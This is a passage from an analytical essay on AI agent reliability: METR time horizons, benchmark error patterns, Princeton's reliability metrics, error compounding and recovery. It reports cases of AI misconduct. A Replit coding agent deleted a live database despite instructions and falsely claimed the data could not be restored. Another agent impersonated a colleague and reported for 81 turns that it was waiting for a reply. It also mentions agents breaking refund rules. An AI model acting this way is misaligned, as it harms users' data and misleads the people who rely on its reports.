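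On the curve fitted to their results, the people succeed 50 percent of the time at tasks of 98 minutes and 22 percent of the time at tasks of 16 hours. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeds 50 percent of the time at tasks of 137 minutes. It does better than the people on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. The people do better on longer tasks because their success rate falls more slowly as task length increases.

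For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released later in 2025, the two curves are nearly parallel and cross at a task length of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. According to the analysis, this number shouldn't be taken seriously, but it does mean that the model beat METR's participants at every length tested. When the analysis assumes that better-motivated people would complete half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22 percent, the crossing point drops to 35.9 minutes.

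So the same model is either ahead of people on all practical tasks or behind them on anything longer than half an hour, depending on an untested assumption. METR thinks its participants had too little incentive to finish the long tasks and says they often failed for irrelevant reasons. An employee who knows the company's code and has a week for the task might do much better.

These data also cannot show who is better at the 99 percent level. METR estimates that measuring performance there would take about 300 very different tasks for each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent of them faulty. A success rate also doesn't measure how much harm the failures do. A programmer who gives up and says so does less harm than an agent that hands in broken code as finished, even if both count as one failure.

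### What the average leaves out

A new system can reduce total deaths while increasing deaths in one group. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians a year, and that driverless cars would kill 30 of each. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but pedestrians would be 50 percent more likely to die, and they may never have chosen to use the new cars. A supporter of the comparative view can accept this because it saves 40 lives. The pedestrians could fairly reply that most of the benefit goes to other people, and ask for a car that is no worse for them.

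Waymo's figures don't show such a transfer. Its cars had 6 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 81. But the gains are uneven. Injury crashes fell by 96 percent at intersections but only 48 percent for front-to-rear crashes, probably because careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind. For cyclists, Waymo reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 19 percent above that of human drivers. The Teoh estimate is based on only three crashes, and its interval runs from 62 percent lower to 269 percent higher, so it is too imprecise to show whether the rate is better or worse than that of human drivers.

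New kinds of error also complicate the comparison. RAND notes that people have little tolerance for mistakes by machines. Some of this is hard to defend, since a death is just as bad when a human causes it. But a drunk driver endangers the people near one car, while a fault in software shared by a whole fleet can endanger people in every city at once, and the fleet's good record before then would not have revealed it. Shared software also has an advantage over human drivers, because engineers who find a fault can correct it in every car, and there is no equivalent fix for drunk driving.

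The comparison can also change after people adopt the system. Cheap robotaxis may attract passengers who would otherwise have taken a train or stayed home. At Waymo's injury rate, each mile that replaces human driving removes 82 percent of an average driver's per-mile risk, and each additional mile adds 18 percent of that risk. Injury crashes would rise only if the taxis added more than about 4.6 miles for every mile of human driving they replaced.

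In office work, people may come to depend on a system that rarely needs intervention. METR expects that an agent needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work. If ten five-minute interventions become five twelve-minute ones, staff spend 60 minutes on them instead of 50. They may also be out of practice. A firm that has dismissed its clerks cannot give them the work when its program fails, so the same failure costs more than it did when the firm decided to automate. The program must then be more reliable to break even.

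## How the errors of learned models differ from those of ordinary software

A firm that compares a program with its clerks by average cost needs to know roughly how bad the program's mistakes will be and which cases it will get wrong. Critics of learned models doubt that anyone can know this. They think the 1 percent of cases a learned model gets wrong are worse than the 1 percent a router gets wrong, because the model's errors can be very large, are hard to predict, and have little to do with how hard a case looks to a person.

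Whether mistakes cluster in the hard cases matters to anyone who checks work. Suppose a clerk and a model each make 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases. If 9 of the clerk's mistakes are among the 100 cases that look hardest, a supervisor who reviews those 100 catches all 9. If the model's mistakes are spread evenly, the same review catches about one.

### Training lowers the average

To train a model, developers give it examples and score its error on each with a number called the loss. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to lower the average loss over all N examples:

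$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

An average loss of 0.01 over 10,000 training examples could mean a loss of 0.01 on every example, or a loss of 100 on one example and none on the rest. If no loss is negative and the average is L, at most a fraction L/k of the examples can have a loss of k or more. A low average therefore makes large errors rare among the training examples, but the model can still be badly wrong on a few of them.

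Loss also doesn't measure how much harm an error causes. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, and a misplaced decimal point in a refund may add no more to the loss than a misspelt name. Developers can penalise dangerous actions more heavily in later training, but they are still improving the model's average performance, and only over the situations they thought to include.

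In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to change anything. It also wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Rabanser and colleagues cite this case and note that an accuracy score counts a deletion the same as a harmless formatting mistake. Replit then separated test databases from live ones, so that ordinary software would limit the harm the agent could do.

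Away from the training examples, a model's behaviour is even less certain. Suppose the examples are the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The line y = x fits them perfectly, but so does

$$y = x + x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

At x = 10, the line gives 10 and the curve gives 5,050. Both have zero loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either. In practice, training tends to find simpler functions, which helps to explain why learned models work on new inputs. But this doesn't guarantee that a model will be right on a particular input. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that agents are not very good at tasks unlike anything on the Internet.

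### Mistakes on easy questions

It is hard to tell whether models fail on easy cases, because the tests contain mistakes too. When models score about 95 percent on a set of school maths problems, developers tend to blame the other 5 percent on bad questions and move on to a harder test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether bad questions explained the remaining errors on fifteen older benchmarks.

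They gave a sample of questions from each benchmark to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory, such as a problem about a farm that has ten stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next. They call the remaining 3,000 questions platinum benchmarks, and a perfect score on them should be possible. Some bad questions may remain, because nobody reread a question if every model agreed with the key.

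The developers were partly right, since bad questions had caused more than half of the apparent errors on eight of the 14 text benchmarks. But other errors were real. In one question, somebody who can't find a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most models identified "it" as the pen rather than the coffee.

The best model, OpenAI's o1 at its highest setting, got 13 of the 2,752 text questions wrong, so it was 99.5 percent reliable. It made no mistakes on ten of the 14 text benchmarks, but by the 3/n rule, a perfect score on 200 questions supports a claim of only 98.5 percent reliability. None of the 24 models tested got all 195 questions right on the benchmark that contains the coffee question.

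Some of the mistakes followed patterns that a person checking the answers would be unlikely to look for. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how many six-seat buses a school needed for 4,422 students. It correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, then added a bus, with the explanation that there can't be a fraction of one. Vendrow and colleagues generated similar problems and found that the model made this mistake more often when the answer had few divisors, and 20 percent of the time when the answer was prime. Three other models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first more than 85 percent of the time.

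In these results, errors are still related to difficulty, but only loosely. Nineteen of the 24 models made no mistakes on arithmetic problems with a single operation, while most made several on high-school maths. However, OpenAI's o3-mini got only 2 of 268 high-school maths questions wrong, but 35 of 164 on one reading-comprehension benchmark where much weaker models missed fewer than ten. A supervisor who reviews the hardest-looking cases will therefore catch some of a model's errors and miss others that a careful child would avoid.

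All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well not make these particular mistakes. Most of the evidence from 2026 is about agents.

### Measuring how agents fail

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, argue that an agent's success rate leaves out most of what makes it reliable. They measure four other things:

- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task;
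- robustness, or whether it copes with changed conditions;
- predictability, or whether its confidence shows when it will fail;
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

A preprint published in February 2026 covers 14 models. The later version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

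The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the remaining 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further tests, the group reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, or changed the format of the data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

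Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the proportion of runs that succeed on a task. An agent that handles the same refund request correctly in three out of five runs scores 0.04 on that task, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36.

For calibration, they sort the tasks into groups by the agent's stated confidence. In each group b, they compare the average confidence c̄ with the share of tasks ȳ that succeeded, and weight the gap by the group's share of all N tasks:

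$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|$$

Suppose an agent is 90 percent confident on 40 tasks and completes 80 percent of them. On 60 other tasks, it is 70 percent confident and completes 40 percent. The gaps between confidence and completion rate are 0.1 and 0.3. Weighting each gap by its share of the tasks gives a score of 1 − (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.78.

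An agent can be well calibrated and still give no warning of which tasks it will fail. If it completes 70 percent of its tasks and reports 70 percent confidence on every one, it scores 1 for calibration. The group therefore also measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

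The safety score multiplies the chance of breaking a rule by the average severity when that happens:

$$S = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Another language model, GPT-4o, checks the record of each task for rule violations by the agent, such as refunding too much. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1.

The group's overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, because the worst harm comes from rare events, which an average hides. An agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a disaster the other 1 percent would score 0.99 for safety, which would probably raise its average. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement that an agent must meet. The safety score has a similar weakness, because it counts the worst violation as only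 four times as bad as a minor one, while deleting a database can easily do thousands of times as much harm as a trivial slip.

### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the models became far more capable over two years but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's airline tasks can go wrong in fewer ways.

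The group posts detailed results in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table compares three models on the airline tasks, using data from the tracker's pages *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*. Claude 3 Haiku is a small model from early 2024, and GPT-5.5 is from 2026.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20.5 percent | 60.3 percent | 79.5 percent |
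| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Success rate kept after rewording | 100 percent | 87 percent | 100 percent |
| Success rate kept after format changes | 94 percent | 89 percent | 92 percent |
| Tasks with no rule broken | 36 percent | 95 percent | 94 percent |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Calibration and rule-following improved a great deal, but consistency hardly changed, even though GPT-5.5 completes almost four times as many tasks as Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku's results are consistent mainly because it nearly always fails. Across the study, larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task.

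The tracker's figures also give some idea of how predictable the remaining failures are. They are consistent with three runs of each task, two fewer than in the paper. If there were three runs, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks, failed every time on two or three, and had mixed results on five. Either 6 or 9 of its 16 failures would then be on tasks it never completed, which users could learn not to give it. The others would be on tasks it completed in some runs, so a user who had seen it succeed would have had no warning that it might fail.

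Learned models can fail when a request is reworded. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an agent correctly books "a flight to NYC departing Friday morning", but when a colleague asks to leave "on Friday AM", it searches for the wrong date. With reworded instructions, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from about 60 to 53 percent, while GPT-5.5's did not fall. Newer models in the study were generally less affected by rewording on the airline tasks, but several still did much worse on GAIA, where misreading a question can lead an agent to run a different web search.

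Changes to the data's format are a mild case of distribution shift. The airline's database might give a departure time as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". With such changes, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from about 80 to 73 percent, a difference of only about five runs, so chance may explain some of the drop. Most models scored well on this test and on recovering from broken tools, though the group notes that real systems change in many ways it did not test.

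Newer models broke rules less often, but their violations were nearly as severe. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64 percent of tasks, with an average severity of 0.7. GPT-5.5 did so in 6 percent, with an average severity of 0.6, although that average comes from only about five violations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all models.

Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The models' estimates of how often they succeed have become more accurate, but on GAIA's open-ended tasks they still don't show which attempts will fail. This limits how far a firm can rely on an agent to pass doubtful cases to a person.

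The study is limited to two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the program that connects the model to its tools) for each, and a different scaffold could change the results. GPT-4o may misjudge violations. The group chose its measures before running the experiments but concedes that the choice was partly subjective. It also turned off the deliberate randomness in the output of models that allow this, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested.

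The airline results also cannot show whether any agent is 99 percent reliable. Even an agent that completed all 26 tasks in all five runs would have only 130 successes, which would support a claim of about 97.7 percent reliability, or less if runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think an agent that works alone on high-stakes tasks needs to be right between 99.9 and 99.999 percent of the time. They are answering the objection that people might tolerate the errors of an agent that is right 99 percent of the time, even if nobody can predict them. By the break-even formula, the higher rates suit tasks where a failure costs about 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as a success brings in. That ratio is plausible for running an industrial plant, but the standard is too strict for most office work.

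### The march of nines

If high-stakes work needs three to five nines of reliability, the effort required for each nine matters. Karpathy told Patel that progress is a "march of nines", in which every nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine. He thinks his team at Tesla achieved two or three more in about five years, and says more remain.

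He first rode in a self-driving car in about 2014, when a friend at what is now Waymo took him around Palo Alto. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was nearly ready. But one perfect drive shows very little. If it covered ten miles, it would rule out only failure rates above about one every three miles.

Karpathy's claim rests on his own experience, and he isn't sure how many nines his team achieved. The Princeton group also expects going from 99 to 99.9 percent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99, but offers no data for this. The group uses this expectation to reject a more optimistic forecast, in which its own reliability scores rise in a straight line and reach 100 percent in about three years. If each nine takes equally long, a system approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations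 for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which the group sent to an American standards body, calls it implausible that agents will reach those levels soon without research aimed specifically at reliability.

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that each additional nine of reliability can take more effort than the last. Google warns that an improvement may cost 100 times as much as the one before, which is far more pessimistic than Karpathy's rule. In the command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures grew more slowly than the total time spent on testing. Even if the two had grown at the same rate, each nine would have taken ten times as much testing as the one before.

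Both could be right, because they count different things. At 99 percent reliability, engineers see one failure in 100 cases, and at 99.999 percent they see one in 100,000. If a company can run 1,000 times as many cars or simulations, its engineers will find failures as quickly as before, and each additional nine may take similar work. A company that can't expand its testing will wait much longer for each nine.

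Some learned models appear to have improved faster. On the platinum benchmarks, OpenAI's error rate (averaged over types of task) fell from 2.4 percent with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 0.75 percent with o1 in December, or about half a nine of reliability in four months. But the November version of GPT-4o did slightly worse than the August one. OpenAI has also not said how much work went into each model, so the scores are not enough to test a claim about effort.

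Patel doubted that self-driving was a good guide to other AI. Engineers spent years teaching cars to recognise their surroundings, whereas language models already have much of that general understanding. He suggested that using a language model in a new field might be more like moving a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy replied that language models still make many mistakes and have gaps that somebody must fill. He agreed that software spreads far more easily than cars. He also limited his argument to work where failure has serious consequences, which includes code that handles personal data but not programs written for fun.

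### Ordinary software also fails without warning

Defenders of learned models can fairly point out that software written by hand has caused similar disasters. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. A program in one of its guidance units had tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed in a space that could hold nothing larger than 32,767. The number was too big, and because nobody had written instructions for that case, the unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same program, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier.

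The program came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well because that rocket picked up sideways speed more slowly. The failure on Ariane 5 was, in effect, due to distribution shift. The calculation that failed had no purpose after lift-off, and storing a number is one of the simplest things a computer does.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its software. The update contained a rule that needed 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. On many of the machines that had already crashed, somebody had to delete the faulty file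 by hand.

So ordinary software has no natural limit on the size of its errors either, and a good record does not show what it will do in new conditions. Even a router's last 1 percent can do harm. On the ARPANET, a fault in one machine's memory disrupted the whole network. The case against learned models therefore has to rest on other differences.

### Finding the cause

The remaining difference is what engineers can do after a failure. When they gave the CrowdStrike program the same file, it crashed again. They could find the instruction that read the missing item, see why it was wrong, and add a check that stops any rule from reading beyond the information supplied. The check removes the whole class of error, including cases nobody has encountered yet. The Ariane inquiry took about six weeks to trace the accident to a single number conversion.

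Engineers can't do the same with the model that added a bus. Vendrow and colleagues could reproduce the mistake and describe when it was likely, but no line of code makes the model round up when an answer has few divisors. The developers can train the model on more problems of this kind, but this changes parameters that it also uses for other things, so they have to test it again to see whether the mistake has gone and whether others have appeared. Often they also lack a complete description of correct behaviour to test against, which is Byrnes's complaint about specifications.

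A learned model's failures can also be hard to reproduce. Rabanser and colleagues found that results varied between runs even after they turned off deliberate randomness. They attribute this to details such as arithmetic rounding and how many requests the server is handling at once. Engineers could remove some of that variation by recording and controlling more of the conditions. But even if they could reproduce a wrong answer every time, they still wouldn't know which change to the model's parameters would correct it without side effects.

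This is a difference of degree. Engineers may never find many of the faults in large programs, and developers can work around a model's known weakness with ordinary software, for example by having the model use a calculator and a fixed rounding rule. A repair also doesn't help the people harmed by the first failure. Finding causes is most useful in systems that run for years and can survive their early mistakes, as routers do, because each repair then protects all later use.

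## Whether errors in long agent runs multiply independently

If each step is 99 percent reliable, errors are independent and a single error ruins the job, an agent will succeed at only 37 percent of 100-step jobs. If it corrects most of its errors, the same per-step reliability could be good enough. The evidence seems to conflict. Success rates on tasks of different lengths suggest that agents do better on long tasks than they would if errors were independent, but records of individual runs show that one error tends to be followed by more.

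### Measuring agents by task length

METR measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task they complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Agents are typically several times faster when they succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

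METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. An agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If h is the 50 percent horizon and t is the length of a task, the chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

A larger β means success falls faster as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for each doubling of task length, or a β of about 0.87 in this formula. At that slope, the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, which matches the ratio in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

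METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's figures imply an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Even the figures below 16 hours are rough. METR says the choice of tasks alone can often change a 50 percent horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Without the 15 percent or so of tasks that are public, the horizon for Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes. The task lengths are uncertain too, since one person's completion time is within a factor of three of the true length in only about 80 percent of cases. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it has little data on the task length at which a strong model's success rate should drop.

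### From a half-life to a falling hazard

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant. For every minute that a person would need for the task, the agent runs the same risk of failing, however far it has come. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so the 50 percent horizon is a half-life:

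$$P = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, and it completes half of all 8-hour tasks, it would complete a quarter of 16-hour tasks. This is the same calculation as multiplying per-step success rates, with minutes in place of steps. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, took the rough fit between this model and METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

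Ord's model also determines the other horizons from the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is about a third as long, the 90 percent horizon a seventh, and the 99 percent horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent. That ratio is about a quarter rather than a third, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months, so he calculated that the 99 percent horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon did. With a doubling time of four months, the delay would be about two years.

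A constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failure in each minute of work, did not fit the results for people. METR's paid professionals succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on less than 1 percent of 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was above 20 percent.

Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change with the length of the task:

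$$P = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(t/h)^{k}}$$

The hazard is constant if the shape k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted in February 2026 that his original model was probably wrong, because k was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

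The table shows the consequences for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 8 hours.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.7 | METR's curve, β = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 92 percent | 85 percent | 86 percent |
| Success on 24-hour tasks | 13 percent | 22 percent | 28 percent |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 3 percent | 12 percent | 20 percent |
| 80 percent horizon | 2 hours 35 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes | 1 hour 37 minutes |
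| 99 percent horizon | 7 minutes | 1 minute 8 seconds | 2 minutes 23 seconds |

A falling hazard helps somebody who needs only occasional success on very long tasks. At 40 hours, the agent succeeds about four times as often with k at 0.7 as with a constant hazard. But a falling hazard also puts more of the risk on short tasks, so the longest task the agent can complete with 99 percent reliability shrinks from 7 minutes to about 1 minute.

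### Why nobody knows the 99 percent horizon

The last two columns of the table differ by only two minutes at 80 percent reliability, but by a factor of two at 99 percent. The gap is much larger in a comparison Ord cites, where the 99 percent horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but says the data do not settle which curve is right.

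METR tested each curve by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the results for the missing family. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's usual curve. A version of METR's curve with the same slope for every model did best, which suggests that the data are too sparse even to estimate a separate slope for each model.

A few failures on very short tasks can also greatly change the estimated horizons. Extending METR's curve for Opus 4.6 from its 50 and 80 percent points gives a 99 percent horizon of about 19 seconds. As an experiment, METR counted every attempt at a task of under 15 minutes as a success. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, but the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original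 curve unusually flat. With the altered figures, the 99 percent horizon would be about four minutes, roughly 12 times as long.

There may be no 99 percent horizon. One alternative curve that METR tried assumes that an agent fails 0.5 percent of the time on even the easiest task. METR chose this figure in light of research on people, who fail at trivial tasks 0.5 to 1 percent of the time. If an agent fails more than 1 percent of the time regardless of task length, no task is short enough for it to be 99 percent reliable.

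The curve for people is another reason for doubt. With k at 0.37, a person with a 50 percent horizon of 8 hours would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to a third of a second. People manage longer tasks than that every day, so either the curve that describes their results over hours must be wrong at the short end, or METR's long tasks must also measure something else, such as whether a contractor bothers to finish. Agents may not give up for the same reasons, but their curve has to be extrapolated just as far.

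METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons. It would need more tasks to measure them, most of them very short, and such tasks are hard to design and time. The 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects the 99 percent horizon to do the same. That is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us how long the 99 percent horizon is now.

### Whether one error leads to another

METR's scores show whether an agent finished a task, not where it went wrong. Sinha and colleagues looked at single steps, using a task so easy that nearly every model got the first step right. They gave each model a list that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half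 of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant success rate of 99 percent per step, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

Long conversations might be harder to handle, or the models might be copying the errors already in them. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then checked whether the model added correctly on turn 100. When all the earlier totals were right, the largest models were almost perfect. Every model, including the largest, did worse as the share of wrong totals rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Training on text prediction may explain it, since a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another.

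Because the researchers planted the errors themselves, this is good evidence that errors can cause further errors. But the effect disappeared in versions of the Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier total was wrong. Those models worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that did not reason. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn at least 80 percent of the time, or about 99.99 percent accuracy per number if errors are independent. Adding numbers is much simpler than the work agents do, but the researchers also report self-conditioning on more realistic tests, such as shopping on a simulated website.

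Self-conditioning can't cause an agent's first error, because until then the history contains no errors. So it doesn't affect the chance of success when a single error ruins the task. If the agent can still recover, self-conditioning may make recovery less likely.

### How often agents recover

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 agent runs. The agents repaired real software in 565 runs, carried out tasks in a computer terminal in 1,851, and analysed biological data in 102. People read each run and marked the first decision that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from a solution. If the agent still completed the task after such a mistake, the researchers counted the run as a recovery.

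Agents recovered in 30.5 percent of the runs in which they made a mistake, but the rate differed greatly between kinds of work. The table also shows the best score among six leading language models at finding the first mistake in a failed run.

| | Software repair | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4 percent | 58.1 percent |
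| Runs that succeeded despite a first mistake | 72 percent | 19 percent |
| First mistakes that the best model located | 26.8 percent | 32.3 percent |

A step was thus 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. This may be partly because one error causes the next, as in the adding task. It may also be partly because some runs involve harder tasks, on which an agent makes more mistakes throughout, so one wrong step is a sign that others are near. Rahman and colleagues did not plant errors, so their data cannot separate these two explanations.

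They attribute the difference in recovery to feedback. Somebody who changes a program can run its tests, and a failing test reveals the mistake even if the agent's own reasoning missed it. On terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to check a correction. Noticing made almost no difference within either kind of work. Software agents recovered in 76 percent of runs whether or not they noticed, and terminal agents in 18 percent when they noticed and 16 percent when they did not. (The overall software figure in the same paper is 72 percent, so these numbers are only approximate.)

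With these rates, it is possible to estimate how much recovery helps an agent that is right 99 percent of the time per step. If r is the share of runs with a mistake that still succeed, and every run without a mistake succeeds, the end-to-end success over n steps is

$$p^n + (1 - p^n)\,r$$

At 99 percent reliability per step, 86 percent of 15-step runs have no mistake. If the agent recovers in 72 percent of the other runs, success rises to 96 percent; if it recovers in 19 percent, success rises only to 89 percent. To reach 99 percent, it would have to recover in 93 percent of the runs that go wrong. Over 100 steps, the 72 percent recovery rate raises success from 37 to 82 percent, but reaching 99 percent would require recovery in 98 percent of the runs with a mistake. So the recovery rates seen in software work make long tasks worth attempting but not highly reliable.

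Even this estimate is too generous, because runs can fail without any clear mistake. In 588 of the 2,518 runs, the agent failed but the annotators could not point to a single decisive error. These failures made up about 42 percent of the runs without a marked first mistake. They built up over several weak decisions that each looked acceptable, so any formula that treats steps as either right or wrong will miss them.

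The recovery figures call for some caution. Rahman and colleagues call them "directional", and the preprint still contains unfilled placeholders. Most of the runs came from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models may recover more often. The definition of a mistake also excludes some small slips, so agents may recover from ordinary errors more often than from those the annotators marked.

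### Finding the mistake afterwards

Agents that don't catch their own mistakes might do better if another model checked their work. Rahman and colleagues tested six models as judges, but none found the exact first mistake in even a third of the failed software or terminal runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best on software and GPT-5.5 on terminal tasks. The judges often came close, with GPT-5.5 naming the right step in 22 percent of the software runs and a step within three places of it in 49 percent. On the biology tasks, which took about ten steps on average, GPT-5.5 found the exact mistake 63 percent of the time.

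Telling whether a run had failed at all was easier, but the judges made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 caught 82 percent of the failed software runs, but 39 percent of the runs it flagged were good. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the failures. A small model that the researchers trained for this task did better, so language models are not inherently bad at it.

A failed run often gives no outward sign of trouble. In about 84 percent of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

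In a study of 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, 72 percent of the records contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on it. A language model labelled the runs, and the sample left out successful ones, so the study cannot show how often agents make such errors and recover. But the results suggest that many failing agents already have the information they need to catch the error.

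Vending-Bench is a more extreme case. In this 2025 test, an agent runs a simulated vending business. Each decision is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. According to Wang, Wen and colleagues, every model tested had runs that derailed after the model misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. When most runs go well and a few collapse, the average profit is a poor guide to how a single run will turn out.

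### A claim that the hazard rises

Mittal (2026) argues in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that the hazard, the chance of a first error at a given step if none has occurred yet, rises during a run. In tests of nine models, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. However, this average includes steps taken after the first error, when further errors are more likely. Accuracy would therefore fall even if the hazard stayed constant, because more of the later steps would follow an error.

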